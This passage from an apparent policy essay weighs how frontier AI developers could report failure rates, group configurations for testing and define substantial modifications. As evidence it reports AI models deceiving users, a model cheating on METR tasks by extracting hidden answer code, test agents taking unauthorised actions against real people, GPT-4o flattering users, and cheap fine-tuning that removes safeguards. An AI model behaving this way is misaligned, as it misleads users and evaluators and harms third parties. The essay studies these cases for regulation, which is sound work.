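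AI models differ from drugs in two other ways, and both favour reports after weeks or months of use. A pill keeps the same formula for years, so a warning in its fifth year still helps patients, but an AI developer can change a model's safeguards overnight and replace the model within months. A widely used model also handles far more requests in a week than a new drug has patients in a year, so rare failures should appear sooner if someone is looking for them.

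### Crash reports without mileage

Driving automation is a closer technical comparison because its software also changes after sale. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers autonomous vehicles under development and ordinary cars with Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

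NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) explains that companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car was towed. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, if the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if an airbag went off. Consumer Reports welcomed the programme's survival but criticised the change, and said that many companies drastically underreport crashes. It is an advocacy group, and its statement doesn't estimate how many crashes go unreported, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

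For anyone designing an AI rule, a more important gap is that the order collects crashes but not the miles each system drove. A company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles therefore looks worse than one with 10 crashes in 1 million, even though its crash rate is one-twentieth as high. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, voluntarily publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for most of its competitors.

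Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. In NHTSA's first release of the data, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 Level 2 crashes. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. Other companies relied more on customer complaints. NHTSA warned against using these counts to compare companies. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its model closely would find more misuse than a careless competitor and so look more dangerous.

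### What AI developers have published

AI developers have released some data from real use since 2025, almost all of it voluntarily. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read the messages. The sample covered only consumer accounts and excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and users who said they were under 18. The paper is a good source on what consumers ask for, but it doesn't report how often any configuration fails.

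Anthropic uses a tool called Clio for similar work. A model summarises each conversation, and the tool groups similar summaries, removes private details and discards groups too small to keep individuals anonymous. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses this method to track what kinds of work people do with Claude. Clio can also find coordinated misuse that a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss.

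Developers report failure rates less often. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's reasoning version had deceived users in 2.1 per cent of responses, compared with 4.8 per cent for o3, an older model. Deception includes claiming to have finished a task that the model hadn't done. OpenAI measured this on conversations that it chose to represent real ChatGPT traffic, and looked for deception partly in the model's chain of thought. Realistic requests make this more informative than an ordinary benchmark, but OpenAI measured the GPT-5 figure before release, and readers can't check how well the sample matched later traffic.

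OpenAI's October 2025 figures on suicidal planning come from actual use. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the estimate a lot. The estimated rate was 0.15 per cent of about 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, so an error of a tenth of that rate would mean 120,000 people.

Google has published the electricity use and emissions of a median text prompt to its Gemini apps. A median is easy to understand but doesn't show how much higher the figures are for the most energy-intensive prompts. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that published figures of this kind usually cover a whole fleet of models rather than the particular model a customer uses. Its worked example illustrates how much better data can change an estimate. For a company spending $100,000 a year on a frontier model, estimates based on spending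 alone come to 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while per-token figures from the provider give a range of 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes.

The same paper reports that no frontier developer discloses how many tokens a model handles over its lifetime. Without such totals, an outsider can't turn a list of banned accounts or blocked attacks into a rate. None of the publications above gives each configuration's share of use and observed failure rate, the two columns the use-weighted formula needs.

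### Harm before the first report

The obvious complaint is that these reports come too late for people a model has already harmed. In the invented case, 92 days is a long time to wait if configuration D has a dangerous flaw.

This is a good argument for keeping pre-release reports and the short incident deadlines in current law, but a weaker one against reporting afterwards, because many failures continue or recur. Doctors learned of the safety events in the drug study years after approval, and that knowledge could still protect later patients. A rule could also shorten the wait by requiring a brief report after the first 30 days, covering only the shares of use and any safeguard that users had defeated. For the invented model, this report would cover use up to 30 May, and the developer could see that day whether D had grown faster than it expected.

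The larger risk is that developers and legislators start to see the later report as a substitute for testing. Neither car nor drug regulation supports that view. Fuel-economy reports follow actual production, but the vehicles also need an emissions certificate before sale.

### Failures that nobody notices

A developer can only report the failures it finds. Users complain about some, but they may not recognise a confident wrong answer. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that evaluates language models from conversations with users, found failures in 45 of 194 conversations. The average satisfaction rating was 4.54 for conversations without failures and 3.02 for those with them. Conversations with factual errors averaged 3.57, while those in which the model misunderstood the request averaged 2.80. Users may have been less bothered by factual errors because they didn't notice them, but only seven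 conversations had such errors, so the difference could easily be chance.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a harder case, a widely used model that runs on the customer's device. The model confidently made things up when it should have been cautious, and refused requests it could have answered. Its confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Since no company server moderates the answers, such errors can reach users without anyone else seeing them.

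Developers can reduce this problem by measuring how much their monitoring misses. They can insert known failures into the monitored traffic and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 70 per cent and flags 0.3 per cent of requests, all of them correctly, the true failure rate is about 0.43 per cent. Developers can also have people check a random sample of the requests that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers check 10,000 of these and find no failures, the failure rate among all unflagged requests could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, or 30,000 failures in 100 million such requests.

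A reporting rule should therefore require developers to report the monitor's detection rate and the sample size alongside the number of failures. This would also help with the problem in the crash data, since readers could tell whether a developer reports many failures because its models fail often or because it looks hard for them. Developers should be penalized for false or missing figures. Penalizing them for each failure they find would discourage them from looking.

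### Private conversations

To find failures in real use, a person or a program has to examine what people type, and some of it is very private. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. A law that forced developers to store and read everything in order to measure these failures would create a new privacy risk.

The agency needs only the totals. Each configuration's share of use is easy to measure, because a developer can count requests without reading any of them. For failure rates, OpenAI's automated classifiers and Anthropic's Clio show that a company can study large numbers of conversations without staff reading most of them. These methods still process private text and make mistakes, so they reduce the intrusion but don't eliminate it.

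Some gaps will remain, and the report should show how large they are. If customers who allow no record make up 30 per cent of B's use, the developer should state that B's failure rate covers only the other 70 per cent. The excluded customers may well use B differently, since banks and hospitals are more likely than hobbyists to insist on contracts that forbid records. The developer could ask a few of the excluded customers to run an agreed test on their own systems and return only the results.

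### Models with open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see most of its use. Anyone can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards, train it further, or copy it for free and pass it on, all without telling the developer. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one may go to a student who never opens the file and another to a company that serves the model to a million people.

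For open models, a law should require developers to report what they can see: use of any version they host themselves, download counts with a warning about what those counts mean, and misuse that others have told them about. Cloud companies that host an open model for customers know how much it is used, and a law could require the largest of them to report that total. The total would leave out use of private copies, which a careful criminal would choose.

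Outside researchers can fill in some of the rest by testing the version that people actually download, as *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* did through the developer interface of the on-device model it studied, and by asking volunteers to share conversations. Neither method produces a reliable rate for all use. A developer that plans to publish weights will never be able to supply the missing figures, so it should have to report more before release, including tests of what the model does with its safeguards removed.

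## Choosing between one report per model and one per configuration

Anyone who downloads an open model and strips out its safeguards creates a configuration that the developer never offered. Closed models also come in several configurations, but the developer chooses most of them. The state laws require one transparency report per frontier model and let the developer choose which configurations the reported results describe. A rule could instead require a report on each configuration. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much a model's results can change while its weights stay the same.

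### Harnesses and effort settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

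The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
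| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a big difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the other, so its effect measured with one harness would not have applied to the other. More effort didn't always help, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort on the Standard harness.

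OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex use the same two settings, so that score is closer to what its customers get.

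Readers can easily mix up results like these. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. Astra's score was nearly thirteen times Sol's in that comparison, but only about eight times Sol's when both used the Standard harness.

But the harness appears to matter less in coding tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a software benchmark with one harness and 55.4 per cent with another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons run each combination only once, and that scores can differ by several points between identical runs. They ran seven models through three coding harnesses and repeated many of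 the runs. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness.

Liu and Han did find some real effects in particular pairings of harness and model. One harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one model, but 14 points higher than one of them with a different model. A developer therefore can't assume that the harness that scored highest with its last model will also score highest with its next.

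### Larger token budgets

Another setting is how many tokens a model may use on a task before the tester stops it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The institute gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same harness and prompts on five benchmarks, then compared scores at the token limits typical of published evaluations with scores at higher limits.

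| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
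| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains have at least two explanations. Published tests on the two software benchmarks already allow large budgets, so there was less left to gain. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its small usual budget.

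Token budgets matter more for hacking, which is also more relevant to catastrophic risk. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found gains of up to 59 per cent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The operator needed no particular technical skill to use the extra tokens, so an attacker could get the same improvement by paying for them.

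### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic sells a single set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both and notes which one each evaluation used. Anthropic generally tests Mythos to learn what the weights can do and Fable to learn what ordinary customers will get.

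Standing instructions can also be a safeguard. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions may not get that improvement. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it used to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign. What most people would call one model therefore has at least four levels of protection.

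Outside testers also work with versions that customers can't get. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. AISI disabled some of the cybersecurity safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to measure their maximum capabilities, as Pinsent Masons explains in its account of an incident during the tests.

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the live internet. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers (filters meant to prevent misuse) disabled. The incident is good evidence that both models are capable of such behaviour, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the version of Sol in ChatGPT would do the same. Readers of a report that gave only the name "GPT-5.6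 Sol" could not tell which version was involved.

### Changes in scoring

Sometimes the number changes while the model and all its settings stay the same. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of software task (again in a skilled person's time) that it completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

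- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual method
- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The second has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks.

All three estimates describe the same attempts by the same configuration, so a rule should not treat them as three configurations. The report should give the scoring method beside the result, and give both results when a different reasonable method changes the result this much. A change belongs to the configuration if it affects what the model does for a user, and to the scoring if it only affects how a tester counts what the model did.

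Feedback during a test is harder to classify. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct. With this feedback, the larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 8.3 without it. Someone asking a hard science question has no answer key, so the feedback inflates the score for that use. A hacker, however, finds out whether an attack worked. The same test condition can therefore be realistic for one risk but not another, and the developer should explain in the report why it chose that condition.

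### The case for one report per model

A model's dangerous capabilities come mainly from its weights, and better settings can make up for weaker weights only by using more computing power when the model runs. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more computing power score higher when all models are given the same amount to run on. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs roughly 25 times as much when it runs to reach the same score. MIRI also finds that scores level off at some number of tokens, whereas AISI saw no plateau in its network attacks, so the limit probably depends on the task. Either way, a government that wants early warning of a model that could help build a weapon should look first at the weights.

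A thief would also get the weights without the filters. A report on the model with its safeguards off would be directly relevant to what the thief could do with it, but a report on the safeguarded product would be of little use.

Another advantage of reporting on the model is that models don't change every day. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular coding harnesses get new versions more than twice a day. They also cite a study that held the model fixed across 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found no significant improvement, although token use nearly doubled. An agency that received a safety report for each of those releases would have learned almost nothing about risk.

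One report is also easier to read than several, though it can still be hard to read. Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos is already more than 200 pages long.

### The case for reporting on configurations

Everyone who uses a model uses it in some configuration. A hospital that buys Fable needs to know how Fable behaves with the tools and instructions its staff will have. A report on the model alone may not include that information, even if every figure in it is correct.

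The other problem is that a report on the model can combine results that no single product achieves together. A developer could take its coding scores from the most capable configuration and its refusal rates from the one with the strongest safeguards. Each choice is defensible, since testers want to know how much a model can do and customers want to know what the safeguards stop. But a reader could wrongly conclude that one product codes as well as the first configuration and refuses as reliably as the second. Anthropic avoids this by labelling its results, though the state laws do not require it to.

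Settings can also affect whether a system follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well agents complied with banking conduct rules, using 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly in a harness that included a reviewer, but 82.1 per cent in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. It was the most compliant of the four models in the first harness and the least compliant in the second, though the models' results overlap statistically, so the exact ranking means little. A bank would still want to know about an 11.5-point drop caused by a software change it might have made itself.

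This argument gets stronger as models improve. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget misses more of what each new model can do. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber ability is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Seventy-two combinations

Suppose a model has four effort levels, three sets of tools, two levels of safeguards and three sets of instructions. The developer could then offer 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 configurations, even with a fixed token budget.

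ARC Prize tested 12 configurations, combining two harnesses with six effort levels, for about $358,500 in total. At the same average price, testing 72 configurations would cost about $2.15 million. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford that for one benchmark, but system cards report dozens. Tests that need human experts would be even harder to repeat for every configuration, because only a limited number of virologists are available to spend a week testing a model.

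More testing would also create more false alarms. If all 72 configurations were equally safe, and the developer compared all 2,556 pairs with the usual 5 per cent significance test, about 128 pairs would appear to differ by chance. Larger tests would detect real differences more reliably, but they cost more. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks, a tester detects a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time.

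So a full report on every configuration is impractical. Regulators of other products have had the same problem for decades, since cars and fridges also come in many versions.

### Grouping cars by what affects the result

The American emissions rules sort vehicles into test groups by the features most related to their exhaust emissions. Under eCFR's *§ 86.1828-01 Emission data vehicle selection*, the manufacturer tests the configuration it expects to have the worst exhaust emissions in each group. If that configuration meets the standard, the others in its group should too.

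Splitting a group is much easier than merging two. A manufacturer that wants smaller groups only has to notify the EPA in writing beforehand. To merge groups that would normally be separate, it needs approval, and according to eCFR its petition should include substantial evidence that all the vehicles have similar emissions. CustomsMobile, which reproduces the same rule, adds that every vehicle in a merged group must be certified to the strictest standard that applies to any of them. Hybrids normally get separate groups for each type of battery technology.

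The vehicle that emits the most of one pollutant may not emit the most of another. For cold tests at 20 °F, the manufacturer has to consider both carbon monoxide and non-methane hydrocarbons, a class of unburned fuel compounds. If it expects different vehicles to emit the most of each, it must test both vehicles, according to FindLaw's *§ 40.86.1828–01 Emission data vehicle selection*.

The fuel-economy rules group the same cars differently. The eCFR defines a "base level" as a combination of basic engine, weight class and transmission class. Each base level contains configurations, which are divided into subconfigurations. GPO's *§ 600.002–93 Definitions* (2011) separates subconfigurations by test weight, the power needed to overcome drag on the road, and anything else the EPA thinks may significantly affect fuel economy. The manufacturer averages its results for each base level and then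 for each "model type", and buyers see the model-type figure on the window sticker.

A car's base level does not depend on its name. In a worked example that CustomsMobile reproduces, cars with the same engine and automatic transmission get 13.8 miles per gallon at 4,000 pounds and 10.6 at 5,000, regardless of which car line the tested vehicle came from. AI configurations should be grouped the same way. Two products with different names but identical settings could share a group, but a single product with two levels of safeguards would need two.

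When a manufacturer changes a car during the model year, the fuel-economy data come from the affected configuration with the highest projected sales, according to the eCFR. The fuel-economy rule uses the most popular car because the data feed an average over everything sold, whereas the emissions rule uses the dirtiest car to stop any configuration from exceeding a limit. An AI rule needs worst-case tests before release for the same reason as the emissions rule, and it needs data from the most popular configurations later, when the developer calculates its use-weighted average.

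### Appliances, trucks and pesticides

American energy rules let an appliance maker treat many products as one "basic model" if they have the same energy source and essentially identical characteristics affecting energy use. For example, a white fridge and a steel-coloured one can share a rating. The maker may also group products that differ somewhat, but it must then give them all the rating of the least efficient. Grouping saves the company money on tests, but the more efficient products lose their better ratings, so a company with a much more efficient version has a good reason to test it separately.

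Trucks vary too much for this to work well, because buyers order different combinations of engine, gearbox, axles, tyres and cab. Since 2019 the European Union has required manufacturers of many heavy trucks to calculate fuel use and carbon dioxide for each truck with a simulation program called VECTO. Manufacturers test and certify components and enter their data into the program, which calculates a result without a test of the whole truck.

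Developers should test complete configurations, because multiplying the failure rates of a model and its filter can understate the rate for the complete system. Suppose a model complies with 8 per cent of harmful requests when its filter is off, and the filter misses 10 per cent of harmful requests overall. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.8 per cent. But the requests the model complies with may also be more likely to get past the filter. If the filter misses half of those, the true rate is 4 per cent, five times the estimate.

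The EU regulates pesticides at two levels. The European Commission approves an active substance, such as glyphosate, and each country then authorises the finished products that contain it. The second step is necessary because other ingredients can be harmful. In 2016 the EU banned POE-tallowamine, an ingredient that helps the liquid spread over leaves, from products containing glyphosate, but allowed glyphosate itself to stay on the market.

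In AI, the weights correspond to the active substance and a configuration to the finished product. A developer could report once on what the weights can do and then more briefly on each group of configurations. The comparison fails when an outside company builds the product. A pesticide maker needs authorisation for its own formula, but the frontier AI laws require the developer to report, and the developer may know little about a harness that a customer recently wrote.

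### A grouping rule for frontier models

These examples suggest a rule with six steps:

1. The developer lists every configuration that it offers, with its effort levels, tools, safeguards and standard instructions.
2. It puts configurations in the same group if they use the same checkpoint, the same tools and the same safeguards. Effort and ordinary instructions may vary within a group, but safety instructions count as a safeguard.
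3. For each serious risk, it selects the configuration in the group that it expects to be worst and explains why.
4. It gives the selected configuration the full set of tests, and the others a shorter automated test to check the choice.
5. It reports the worst result it finds as the result for the whole group, along with the settings and the scoring method.
6. It may split groups freely. To merge them, it has to show the agency that their results are similar, and the merged group takes the worst result.

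If none of the three instruction sets in the earlier count changes the safety rules, the three sets of tools and two levels of safeguards make six groups of 12 configurations each. The developer then runs six full sets of tests instead of 72. It may need a few more if the worst configuration in a group differs from one risk to another.

Effort can vary within a group because anyone who can use a model at low effort can usually switch to high, so testing the worst setting shows what those users could get the model to do. Safeguards are different because an ordinary customer can't turn Fable into Mythos. If Anthropic put both in one group and reported the worst result, Fable would look far more dangerous than it is.

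Configurations with different tools need separate groups because tools change what can go wrong. A model without tools can explain how to break into a server, while one with a command line and internet access can try to break in. Malicious instructions hidden in a web page can affect a model only if it reads web pages.

Many smaller settings don't need groups of their own but should still appear in the report. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* sensibly proposes that a detail belongs in the record if leaving it out could change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Token budgets clearly pass this test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to specify the version, the temperature and the instructions they used. It also asks for confidence intervals, since a score of 83 out of 100 is consistent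 with a true rate anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent.

All this could fit into one document with a common part on the weights and a short part for each group. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* accepts that a single document is easier to publish and navigate. But it recommends also keeping separate records of the model, the system and each evaluation, linked by version numbers, so that a developer that swaps a filter can see which results the change affects. Developers already do some of this. Anthropic covers two configurations in one card, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, with safeguards adapted to each.

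### Applying the rule to the invented model

The invented developer offers four configurations. To apply the rule, we need a few more details about their settings.

| Configuration | Effort | Tools | Safeguards | Group | Harmful test requests it complies with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | None | Normal | 1 | 0.2% |
| B | High | None | Normal | 1 | 0.5% |
| C | High | Web and code | Normal | 2 | 1% |
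| D | High | Web and code | Reduced | 3 | 8% |

A and B share a group because they differ only in effort. The developer expects B to be the worse of the two, so it runs the full tests on B. C and D each have their own group. The report on 1 May contains a common part about the weights and three results: 0.5 per cent for A and B, 1 per cent for C, and 8 per cent for D.

With the true shares of use, those results give a weighted rate of 0.645 per cent, while the actual rate is 0.465 per cent. The report overstates the risk by more than a third, entirely because it uses B's higher figure for A. That error is tolerable in a safety report. If the developer thinks it is unfair, it can split the group and run the full tests on A as well.

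Three results are also more useful than one figure for the whole model, and they take little extra time to read. Ordinary customers would learn little from D's 8 per cent alone, since they can't use D, and reporting only A's 0.2 per cent would hide the results for C and D.

D is also the natural choice for measuring dangerous capabilities, since its safeguards are least likely to interfere. Those results belong in the common part of the report, because they describe what anyone who stole the weights or defeated the safeguards could do. They may still understate the model's maximum capabilities, since a helpful-only version, which the developer doesn't offer to anyone, could do more.

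### When the expected worst case is wrong

The developer chose B because it assumed that more effort leads to more harmful answers. This is plausible but could easily be wrong, because at low effort a model may answer before it has considered what the request is for. If A actually complies with 0.9 per cent of harmful requests, the weighted rate is 0.885 per cent, and the report's figure of 0.645 per cent, which was supposed to err on the safe side, is more than a quarter too low. Results don't always rise or fall steadily with a setting. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with low effort.

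The shorter test in step 4 should catch some of these mistakes if it is large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, the developer would need to send roughly 7,000 requests to each configuration. That is practical when a program sends short questions and marks the answers, but not when each test is a hacking task that uses millions of tokens. A much smaller test would still expose a configuration that failed 8 per cent of the time.

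Briefly testing every untested configuration in a group is better than spot-checking a few. If one of the 11 untested configurations is the real worst case, checking three at random finds it only 27 per cent of the time.

The worst configuration can also depend on the risk. High effort and a full set of tools probably make a model most useful to an expert attacker. Low effort might increase the risk of careless compliance, and web access might increase the risk from hidden instructions. Developers should test each risk in the configuration where it is worst, following the approach of the cold-weather emissions rule.

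Testing may not reveal a worst case for token budgets, because scores may keep rising as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per attempt. A developer that stopped there would have measured only a lower bound on its model's capability. Developers should report results at several budgets, as AISI recommends, and state whether the score was still rising when the test ended. An agency could also set a common budget for each risk, based on what a well-funded attacker might spend, so that results from different companies are comparable.

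Finally, customers and researchers build configurations the developer never listed. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code, and saw it build search programs, planners and small libraries for individual games. A developer can't test every harness outsiders will write, but it can test a strong one of its own and compare it with the best public one before release. If an outsider later gets a much worse result than the one reported for the group, the developer chose the wrong worst case and should have to test again.

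## Deciding when a change calls for a new report

After developers report on a model, they continue to train it, connect it to new tools, and loosen or tighten its filters. The state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but California, New York, and Illinois all let each large developer define the phrase in its own framework.

A developer can therefore set a high threshold and never owe a second report on the same model. It can also change an inconvenient threshold, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers also owe a new report after a substantial modification, but California's act doesn't require them to have a framework, so nobody has to decide what counts as substantial for them.

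Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their own commitments. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In an early example from February, a watchdog group cited OpenAI's own safety commitments in alleging that the company had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A vague definition of substantial modification would give a watchdog much less basis for an accusation.

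### Definitions in the companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a fairly definite test for whether a new version of a model is a substantial modification. After a post-training run (further training that follows a model's main run), the company checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If so, it asks whether the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The new version counts as a substantial modification only if both answers are yes.

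Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. This keeps a developer from avoiding a new assessment by splitting a large gain into smaller updates. Suppose a gain of 5 points on some test calls for a new assessment, and a developer releases four updates that each add 3 points. No update gains 5 points over the one before it, but the second is already 6 points above the last fully assessed version.

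The test's weakness is that it only covers gains in capability, so a version that is no more capable but refuses fewer dangerous requests would not count. Google DeepMind assesses safeguards separately, but its definition of a substantial modification doesn't include weaker safeguards. The test also has no numerical threshold. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers v3.1 an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds similar problems at other companies, whose frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

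OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which a copy on ConductAtlas dates to 28 May 2026, serves as the company's framework in both California and the EU. It does not define a substantial modification, which is surprising because California's act requires the framework to describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI could point to a passage saying it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, partly to find out whether its report needs an update. But the framework's rules for updating reports apply only to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

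Those rules are also slightly narrower than the Code of Practice they are meant to implement. The Code (Samwald et al.) waives the six-monthly update for a model whose capabilities, tendencies, tools and permissions have not changed. OpenAI's version of the exception requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. A model that became more deceptive without becoming more capable would not qualify for the Code's exception but could qualify for OpenAI's. The difference may be loose drafting, since OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of its EU framework. The document also keeps the Code's general rule that an update is due when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks.

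That general rule is the best of these definitions because it is based on whether the old report's argument still holds, which the size of a change doesn't reliably show. But it relies on the developer's own judgement, as does the safety-case trigger for internal models.

Anthropic published its framework for the California act on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic called for a federal law under which developers would update system cards when models are "substantially modified". The proposal as summarised there doesn't specify how large a change must be to count. If Congress adopted only those words, the federal law would have the same gap as California's.

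### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

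OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well on the usual tests, and people who tried it in a small experiment seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it beforehand.

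California's act was not yet law, and GPT-4o may have been too small for it to cover. A similar update to a frontier model today would probably not require a new report either. Google DeepMind's test would not count the update, because it would not make the model more capable. Even if the developer filed a report, it would not have to mention flattery, which is not a "catastrophic" risk.

The GPT-4o case is evidence about behaviour, and it doesn't show that a minor update could enable a model to design a weapon. But small updates can also remove refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke the safeguards trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The model is old and they were trying to break its safeguards, but they needed very little training to do it.

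### Added computing power

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission already uses added computing power to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. The company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original carries systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

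Suppose the invented developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model. An outside company that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations to modify it would become a provider. A company that used 9 × 10^25 would not, although that is almost enough computing power to train a frontier model from scratch under California's definition.

This test determines which company is responsible, so it doesn't help when the original developer changes its own model. The guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the developer could double the computing power without creating a new one. Whether its report is out of date would then depend only on the Code's update rules.

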